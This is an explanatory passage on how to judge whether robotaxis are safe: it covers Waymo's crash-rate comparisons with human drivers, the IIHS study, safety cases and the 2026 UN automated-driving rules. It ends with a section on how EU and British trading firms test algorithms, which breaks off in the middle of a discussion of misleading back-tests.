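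Both sides of the comparison count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has done no worse than either of them, but counting crashes would make its rate one in 100 miles, which is twice as high. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into a stationary robotaxi.

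The reduction is statistically significant for every type of injury crash that the page lists, but its size varies. Waymo had 97% fewer injury crashes that involved no other vehicle or road user, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. It had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which a car can do less to prevent when it is the one in front. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, there were too few head-on crashes (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) to establish a difference for either type.

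Results for single cities can look more conclusive than they are. The page shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles. Waymo had no such crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about two. By the formula, that record is consistent with any rate up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate there of 0.22.

Waymo's latest study in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), uses the same methods on a shorter record of 56.7 million miles. It found 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

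The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way, by leaving the human figures alone and removing from the robotaxi figures any incident that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Companies had filed 1,692 reports with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents during manual driving or on private property, and events that were not really crashes, the researchers had 736 incidents. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police about 159 of them. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

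Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues had too few crashes to tell whether Waymo was safer than human drivers around cyclists. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger record, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists against an expected 65, is much stronger evidence about cyclist safety.

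### Deaths

Waymo counts deaths among crashes with a "serious injury or worse" and does not publish a separate figure for them. It had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

Waymo's driverless record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died in hospital. With one death in 270 million miles, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate is 1.76 per 100 million miles. That is well above the national rate of 1.09, so the record does not yet show that Waymo's rate is lower.

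However, the national rate is not a good benchmark for Waymo, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues collected data that allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Against this benchmark, a fleet that drove 270 million miles would pass with one fatal crash and narrowly fail with two. A conclusion that depends on a single crash and on the choice between two reasonable benchmarks is unreliable. The large fall in serious injuries is better, though indirect, evidence that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people.

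### Other operators

No comparable figures exist for any other robotaxi company. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the competitors' vehicles crash.

Understanding AI found that Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two in the seven months it studied, including crashes of cars with safety drivers. Tesla reported none from August onwards, but it redacts nearly all the important details from its reports. In China, Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026. The Chinese government does not release crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes.

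Crash counts can mislead when they don't account for miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 US incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo, which accounts for about two-thirds of the reports, roughly tripled its driverless miles between those years, so the increase does not by itself show that safety got worse. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025, so the two counts are not fully comparable.

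Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, but acknowledges that the comparison can't show crash rates. If a third of one company's crashes are rear-end collisions, the company may have many rear-end collisions or few crashes of other kinds.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's critics object that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". British and UN standards refer to a careful and competent driver, but no crash rate exists for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's lead over the average driver is still large enough for a rough comparison. Careful drivers would match Waymo only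 if their injury-crash rate were 18% of the average, which seems unlikely because care does not prevent every collision. In 72 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, someone else ran into the Waymo, and many of those drivers would have hit a careful person's car too.

Insurance data provide a somewhat tougher benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers are not necessarily more careful.

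Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human rate even without the correction for unreported human crashes. Removing that 32% adjustment lowers Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. The choice of area matters more than the correction. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 in their IIHS study. The gap is partly due to the correction and partly because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. This difference in coverage may also be why the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. Waymo's method is fairer for a taxi service in the city centre, but its San Francisco injury crash rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than even the IIHS benchmark,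 a comparison that is biased against Waymo.

Waymo's cars may also drive in easier conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that they stick to urban roads mapped in advance. Leaving freeways out of the human figures removes one large difference, but others remain. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%). Neither company nor government figures break down miles by speed limit or lighting, so nobody can correct for these differences properly. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

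Some robotaxis have nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars involved in crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people aboard. This probably explains part of the fall in injuries but not most of it, because crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

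Another objection is that the crash record measures Waymo's software and remote staff together, since a car can request information from a human agent when its software cannot interpret a situation. This is the right measure for passengers and pedestrians, because the combined service is what they encounter. But the record does not show how the software would perform alone or with far fewer agents per car. If Waymo cut its remote staff, it would have to show that the old results still applied.

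Comparisons of crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers miss some harm. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records do not list vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash changes neither Waymo's injury rate nor the human benchmark. The same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers, but it could favour robotaxis if they stop in bad places more often than people do.

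### Software that keeps changing

The formulas assume one system with one rate, but Waymo updates its software and hardware and pools the miles from all versions. Streetsblog (2026) raised the concern that a big software change can bring new problems, and a pooled record could hide them for some time.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles, or nearly 4 million a week. If the company installed a faulty release on every car and the fleet had injury crashes at the human rate for six weeks, there would be about 88 injury crashes instead of the usual 16. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.91 per million miles, still 76% below the human rate, even though the faulty release was no safer than an average driver.

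Anyone who looked at those six weeks separately would notice the fault quickly. Waymo can check each release for changes in common events soon after installing it, but rare events take much longer to check. If a new release doubled the rate of serious injuries, the fleet would most likely still have none in six weeks. Six weeks without a death would not rule out a death rate as high as about 13 per 100 million miles, roughly twelve times the national rate of 2013.

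Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of its record, and that studies of other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, also group different versions and even different manufacturers. The first point has some force, because about four-fifths of Waymo's miles date from after the 56.7-million-mile study, and the reduction in injury crashes has risen slightly, from 79% to 82%. The many updates since then evidently did not make the cars much worse overall. The second point is weaker, because pooling versions is a good way to find out whether a technology has helped, but a regulator may need to know whether to allow next week's version. Waymo accepts this distinction and relies on separate checks before each release.

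### Before the first deployment

A new system has no driverless record, and building one would put the public at risk. Test drives with a person behind the wheel are safer, but they measure the system and the person together. If the tester takes over before a possible collision, engineers have to work out whether the system would have avoided it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects.

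Simulation saves miles because engineers can skip the uneventful ones. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that its system crashes in fewer than one in a million of these cases. By the formula, it needs about 3 million cut-ins without a crash. Those would take 30 billion miles on the road, but a simulator can run them one after another. The calculation still depends on someone measuring how often cars cut in on real roads, and on the simulated cars and sensors behaving enough like real ones. Regulators now expect manufacturers to demonstrate that similarity.

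Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in the place of each driver. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's road record cannot yet provide. But it covers only crashes that people had, and a driving system can make mistakes that no person would.

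Staged rollout limits the harm that such mistakes can do. After *n* miles without a death, the highest rate still open is 3.00/*n*, so the next *m* miles could bring up to

3.00 × *m* / *n*

expected deaths. If each stage is only as long as all the previous ones together, this limit stays at three. If a stage is ten times as long, it rises to 30. Waymo had driven just under a million driverless miles by the end of 2022 and drove about nine million more in 2023, according to the figures in the IIHS study. Its clean record up to then would have been compatible with about 32 expected deaths in 2023. None occurred, but the company needed other evidence to justify expanding that fast.

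Slower growth also means more people are hurt in crashes if the system is safer than human drivers, because people go on driving in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock wanted regulators to plan for this uncertainty. Under their proposal, pilot projects would supply data, safety boards would review the results on a fixed schedule, and the requirements would change as the evidence came in.

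## The safety case: how a manufacturer argues that a driving system is safe

A driving record cannot show whether next month's software is safe, and a new company has no record at all. Manufacturers therefore combine simulations, track tests, road tests and design rules into one written argument, called the safety case. It consists of claims, such as "the car detects oncoming vehicles in time"; evidence that an outsider can inspect, such as a test log; and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

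The railway and nuclear industries used safety cases long before carmakers did. Engineers usually draw them as trees, with one broad claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

### One left turn, in pieces

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi turns left across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk in a city where people drive on the right. The claim covers one software release, on streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. This fragment of a safety case has only a handful of claims, while a full one might contain thousands.

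The manufacturer first has to turn "unreasonable risk" into a measurable limit, here one collision per million left turns, which it has to justify elsewhere in the case. It then splits the claim into four sub-claims and allows each a quarter of the limit, or one collision in 4 million turns. Each sub-claim has at least one defeater, a fact or doubt that undermines the claim if left unanswered.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
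|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles in time. | In recorded traffic, the camera and the lidar each missed 1 vehicle in 1,000. | Heavy rain can blind both sensors at once. |
| It turns only when the gap is long enough. | It had no collision in 12 million simulated turns. | Simulated drivers may brake for the robotaxi more readily than real ones. |
| It copes with vehicles it cannot see. | In 400 track tests with a parked van blocking the view, it crept forward and waited until it could see far enough. | A bus waiting opposite can hide a motorcycle however far the car creeps. |
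| It stops safely if something fails. | Engineers caused 500 sensor and computer faults, and the car braked to a standstill each time. | Halfway through the turn, a standstill leaves the car across the oncoming lane. |

What counts as "in time" depends on the gap. If the turn takes 5 seconds and the manufacturer wants a margin of 2 seconds, an oncoming vehicle at speed *v* has to be at least

*d* = *v* × (5 + 2)

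away when the turn begins. At 50 km/h that is 97 metres, but at 70 km/h it is 136. A car whose sensors reach 110 metres would be safe only if nobody were speeding.

The first defeater is a matter of arithmetic. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss the same vehicle once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Assume one oncoming vehicle per turn, and one collision for every ten vehicles that both sensors miss. The result is one collision in 10 million turns, well within the allowance. But suppose it rains heavily during 1% of turns, and each sensor then misses one vehicle in 20. In heavy rain both miss one in 400, which by itself amounts to

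0.01 × 1/400 = 1/40,000

of all vehicles. That means one collision in 400,000 turns, ten times the allowance, although each sensor can still have an average of 1 miss in 1,000. The manufacturer could add a radar that works in rain, or exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain (ODD). In either case it would need new evidence, for instance that the car recognises heavy rain quickly enough to stop driving in it.

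The 12 million simulated turns are just enough to support the second sub-claim, since a record with no failures supports a failure rate of at most three divided by the number of trials. But they are weak evidence if the simulated drivers brake for a turning car more readily than real drivers do. The manufacturer could film real junctions, measure how often and how hard people brake, and adjust the simulator to match.

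For the third sub-claim, the manufacturer could program the car to assume that a motorcycle is behind the bus and to wait until the bus has gone. The fourth requires a design change, because the car has to finish the turn on its remaining sensors and stop in the side street. To do this, it needs a backup computer that can drive for several seconds after the main one fails.

Even if all these repairs work, the case is incomplete because none of the four sub-claims covers people walking across the side street. The robotaxi could pick a safe gap in the oncoming traffic and then hit a pedestrian at the end of the turn. This defeater concerns how the main claim was split, so a reviewer who checks only the evidence under each sub-claim will miss it.

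### Where explanations of the model come in

The first sub-claim depends on a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images. Suppose engineers draw saliency maps for 200 vehicles that the network detected at night, and nearly all the maps are brightest around the headlights. The network may have learned to find headlights rather than vehicles. The engineers then erase the headlights from the recordings and run the network again, and it misses one vehicle in 30 instead of one in 1,000.

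The engineers now have another defeater, because some drivers forget to switch their headlights on. The maps showed them where to look, but the miss rate with the headlights erased is the evidence that belongs in the safety case. If the maps had been brightest around the whole vehicle, they would have slightly supported the sub-claim. Jia and colleagues gave explanations a similar role in their argument about ventilators.

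A manufacturer might also want to submit the sentences that some driving models generate, such as "waiting for the oncoming van". It would first have to show that these sentences affect what the car does. In experiments by Manalu and colleagues, they often had little effect on it.

### Methods for building the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes defeaters a standard part of a safety case. The manufacturer has to answer each one or openly accept the risk that remains. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list the five kinds of step that the method allows in an argument. All five occur in the left-turn example:

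- Concretion makes an abstract claim specific, as when "unreasonable risk" becomes one collision per million turns.
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about simulated turns in place of one about real turns.
- Decomposition splits a claim into simpler ones.
- Calculation combines numbers, such as the miss rates of two sensors.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or an analysis.

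Each step can also have a side claim that justifies it. The side claim for the substitution is that simulated drivers behave like real ones, and the side claim for the decomposition is that the four sub-claims cover everything that can go wrong. Writing these down makes it harder to overlook the polite drivers and the missing pedestrians. The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is an ideal for a car on public roads, because new footage may always show a junction where drivers behave differently.

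UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that a case has to deal with, along with common mistakes, and requires an assessment by people independent of the developers. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. A list like this would probably have revealed the missing pedestrians, because a manufacturer has to state how it dealt with other road users.

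The University of York's method for machine-learned components, AMLAS, covers a smaller part of the safety case in more detail. It has six stages, and engineers add evidence to the case at each one. For the network that detects vehicles, they would first decide what the network has to do in the car, then turn "see oncoming vehicles at 136 metres" into precise requirements for it. They would check that the training images include motorcycles, rain and unlit cars, and record how they trained the network. Finally, they would test it on images that its developers had not used and confirm that it still works once it is running in the car. Chen and colleagues object that AMLAS involves a lot of manual work and concentrates on development, so it gives less guidance on systems that keep adapting after launch.

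Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, think Assurance 2.0 also lacks a standard way to split a claim so that nothing is left out. They propose a template that divides a system's life into requirements, testing and the period after launch. At each stage, the manufacturer considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "measurement", for example, the robotaxi's manufacturer would have to show that the instruments it used to check the lidar were accurate. A template helps with familiar kinds of omission, but somebody still has to think of specific hazards, such as a motorcycle behind a bus.

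The industry standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a computer that fails in mid-turn. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot see through heavy rain. The working group of MISRA, a British-based vehicle-software consortium, at first wrote guidelines only for arguments under ISO 26262. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) treats personal transport as a service, and covers manufacturing, operation, maintenance and decommissioning as well as development. Maintenance matters for the left turn because a mechanic who refits a lidar at a slight angle can invalidate every detection test.

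Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* describes how the company sorts hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers hazards in the hardware and software, such as a failed sensor, and the behavioural layer covers hazards in how the car drives. The third layer covers hazards in running the service, such as a stationary robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Before a release, Waymo predicts that the remaining risk will be acceptable, and afterwards it compares the prediction with what happens on the road. The paper sets out this method but not the evidence, so an outsider can use it to judge whether the method is sensible but not how well Waymo's results support its safety claims.

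### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved two nearly identical sets of rules. Both require a safety case, but they have different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. It is for type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in another without further approval (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). More than half of the agreement's 62 members voted, all in favour (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

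Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can write into its own law, and it involves no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is still expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of a GTR. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

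The Regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations notified governments, unless at least 13 of the 62 members object.

Both sets of rules have five main elements.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, with fixed procedures and responsibilities for safety from development until after the cars are on the road. According to Sidley, independent auditors from inside and outside the company have to examine it periodically. If a test car cut off a motorcycle during the left turn, an auditor might ask who received the report and whether that person could have stopped the next release. The duties extend to suppliers, so a carmaker that buys its driving software cannot leave safety to the seller.

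Manufacturers can test in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, but must show how far they can rely on each. The robotaxi's manufacturer might drive the same 200 turns on a track and in the simulator, then compare braking distances and when the car first detected each vehicle. Authorities judge whether the environment suits the claim that the tests are meant to support, and can demand more tests.

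The third element is the safety case, which Sidley calls the "center of gravity" of the rules because the manufacturer uses it to show that it has identified the hazards and reduced the risk to a reasonable level. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the case under the Regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the GTR.

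Authorities can then run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), suggests that an assessor choose scenarios based on the ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be run in a simulator and may go beyond the ODD. For example, an assessor could introduce snow as the robotaxi waits to turn, to check whether it detects that it should not be driving. But if assessors choose scenarios only from the manufacturer's claims, they may fail to test with pedestrians when the safety case omits them.

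Finally, manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service. Sandhu and colleagues report that manufacturers must notify authorities of critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. The rules are also based on the assumption that a car does not learn on the road in ways that change its driving, so until the next update it runs the software that the authority assessed.

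Monitoring is most useful if it picks up warning signs before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented research on such signs in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Researchers used recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements distinguish a crash from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. The robotaxi's manufacturer could similarly count left turns that gave an oncoming driver less than a second to spare. If these doubled after an update, the manufacturer would have a warning long before the collision figures changed.

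In March 2026, Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Approval will therefore depend a good deal on the judgement of the people who read the case.

Those people will not have the official guidance at first. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date, about two months after the Regulation should take effect. Until then, they have drafts, which include a chapter on how to structure a safety case.

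### The position in the EU, Britain, China and the United States

| | National rules in December 2026 | Relevant UN text |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for most driverless types | Regulation 185, once it is in force |
| Britain | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, which is not yet possible | Regulation 185, once it is in force |
| China | A mandatory standard for new vehicle types from July 2027 | The GTR, through China's own rules |
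| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; no federal standard for automated driving | The GTR, if the regulator adopts any of it |

The EU has approved driverless vehicles in small series since 2022, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. The limit still applies to robotaxis, but in March 2026 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted it for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

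For valet parking, the EU relies much more on fixed tests than the UN rules do. The manufacturer states the smallest road user its system can detect. Testers place an object of that size in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing. The system must avoid every collision with anything in its direction of travel. Nobody could impose that standard on a robotaxi in city traffic. Fixed tests suit a car park because it has few kinds of hazard, and a slow car can nearly always stop.

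British manufacturers will be able to seek approval under the UN Regulation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. Before an approved car can legally drive itself, the government must also authorise it under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

China's standard, GB 44721:2026, has a separate legal basis but is fairly close to the UN rules. In January 2026, the Chinese delegate told the drafting body that China's rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that has prepared a safety case for Europe can probably reuse much of it in China, but will have to meet further requirements there.

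The United States voted for the GTR, though Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't copy the text into US law. One obstacle is that US vehicle standards have to be objective. They can require a headlight to produce a certain brightness, but not a manufacturer to argue convincingly. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirms that these will have to be "stated in objective terms", with objective test procedures.

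Safety cases may instead enter US practice through voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket, or public file for comments, which will accept comments until 31 July 2027. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will publish draft chapters one at a time and then combine them to replace guidance from 2017. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and safety management systems.

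NHTSA reports that, between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up of crash reports on automated and driver-assistance systems contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. It can intervene earlier when vehicles, such as those without a steering wheel, need an exemption from standards. Since June 2025 it has granted these exemptions with conditions that it can change as the system develops. For example, it might let a manufacturer start with slow vehicles in one district and widen the permission later, similar to the staged rollout in a cautious safety case.

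### An argument in the manufacturer's favour

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a robotaxi turns safely will collect successful turns. Leveson thought that engineers analyzing safety should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

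The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

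A robotaxi company with millions of safe miles could easily make the same assumption. Its record is evidence, as the Nimrod's was, but it can make a new hazard seem less urgent. Chen and colleagues mention a related habit, in which engineers draw up the diagram of a safety case to document decisions they have already made, when the argument can no longer influence the design.

An authority can correct a biased safety case only if its staff have the time and expertise to challenge it. Suppose a case contains 3,000 claims and a reviewer can examine ten a day. Five reviewers would need 60 working days, in which time the manufacturer might release new software three times. Many approval authorities also have long experience with brakes and headlights but little with neural networks. End-to-end systems are even harder to review. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider special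 provisions for them, because reviewers can see little of how these systems reach decisions and may be unable to reproduce a failure.

Mutual recognition makes the competence of each approval authority more important, because other countries rely on its decisions. In January 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the Regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. One weak authority could therefore let an unsafe system into dozens of countries, and a manufacturer has a reason to apply where it expects the easiest questions.

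The Regulation's text does not always help reviewers either. A British paper of September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirements. Britain asked whether to align the two parts or remove some of the assessment provisions.

In the United States, Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if manufacturers certify their own vehicles and nobody else checks the argument. It recommended that the agency evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to do so.

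### Independent review, defeaters and fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who know the equipment. He suggested the name "risk case" to discourage the assumption that the equipment is already known to be safe.

Independent assessment is the usual remedy, and both UL 4600 and the UN rules include it. It helps when assessors have time, expertise and no financial reason to approve, but the manufacturer often pays the assessor, who may hope for more work. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check BAE's work properly. Requiring assessors to publish their objections and the manufacturer's answers would make it harder for them to approve a case without reading it.

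Listing defeaters explicitly is a response to Leveson's point, since engineers must look for reasons their claims could be false. The list also gives reviewers something concrete to check. For example, a left-turn case for a city where it rains is suspicious if it lists no defeater involving rain. However, a manufacturer that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it knows how to answer. Chen and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain problems. A partial solution is to have a separate team look for defeaters and reward it for those that hold up under scrutiny.

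The other reply is that fixed tests would be worse for open-ended driving. Suppose a left turn varies in only six ways: the speed of the oncoming vehicle, its type, the light, the rain, the width of the road and what blocks the view. With five values for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At 20 a day, a test track would need more than two years to try each one once, and real junctions vary in many more ways. A regulator would have to choose a few dozen, and manufacturers would learn to pass those. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running.

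This is a strong argument against relying on fixed tests alone, but it does not show that they are useless. If a car hits a dummy pedestrian, even an authority with few experts can see that it failed, and the manufacturer cannot argue otherwise. A small set of compulsory tests, plus scenarios that the manufacturer does not know in advance, would set a minimum standard that no argument could lower. The safety case would then have to cover everything the tests leave out. The UN's confirmatory tests could work this way if authorities chose some scenarios independently of the manufacturer's claims.

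The rules are likely to change as authorities gain experience. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls them a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. A new UN working group, which first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its topics include safety cases, end-to-end systems and early warning signs from cars in service.

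## How trading firms test their algorithms and limit the damage they can do

In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a driverless car. A trading firm that already has a licence can usually start using a new algorithm without outside approval. The firm has to test the algorithm first, limit the orders it can send, watch it while it trades and be able to stop it at once. Every year, the firm assesses whether it has done all this properly.

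The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) sets out the detailed EU requirements. Traders and lawyers call it RTS 6, short for "regulatory technical standard 6". It has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The British text of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the same regulation under its final number, has the same articles on validation, stress tests and software changes.

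### Tests before launch

Before a firm uses the algorithm that sells 10,000 shares in fifty child orders, RTS 6 requires it to test the algorithm in an environment separate from its trading systems, so that a mistake cannot send a real order. The tests have to show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, that it keeps working under market stress, and that the firm can switch it off. The firm also checks that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange. For example, when the exchange confirms a sale, the algorithm should subtract those shares from the number it still has to sell.

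Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch. Beforehand, the firm limits the number of different shares the algorithm may trade, the number of venues it may use, and the price, value and number of its orders. For the first week, it might allow the algorithm to sell up to 1,000 of one company's shares a day on one exchange. Algorithms that only decide what to buy or sell, and leave a person to place the order by hand, are exempt from the testing requirements.

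In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), looked at how ten firms that trade with their own money apply these rules. It found that the firms released algorithms slowly, some starting with small pilot trades that their staff examined closely. Simulations varied much more. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past crises, and some did both. The best firms added each new crisis to their test data soon after it happened, but other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few situations. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's tests.

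### Why a good back-test proves little

A back-test runs a trading strategy on past market data to see how much it would have earned. Firms often test many strategies and keep the best one, which makes its result misleading.

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies, none of which has any skill, so that each would earn nothing on average in the long run. By luck, some will have done well on the past data. Measure each result in standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an average. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one result is below *z*, and the strategies are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are below *z* is Φ(*z*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The best result is as likely as not to exceed the value at which

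Φ(*z*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = ½, which gives *z* ≈ 3.2.

The firm should expect a result this good from the best of 1,000 strategies, even if all of them are worthless. It would be impressive if the firm had tested only one strategy, because luck would produce it only about once in 1,450 tries.

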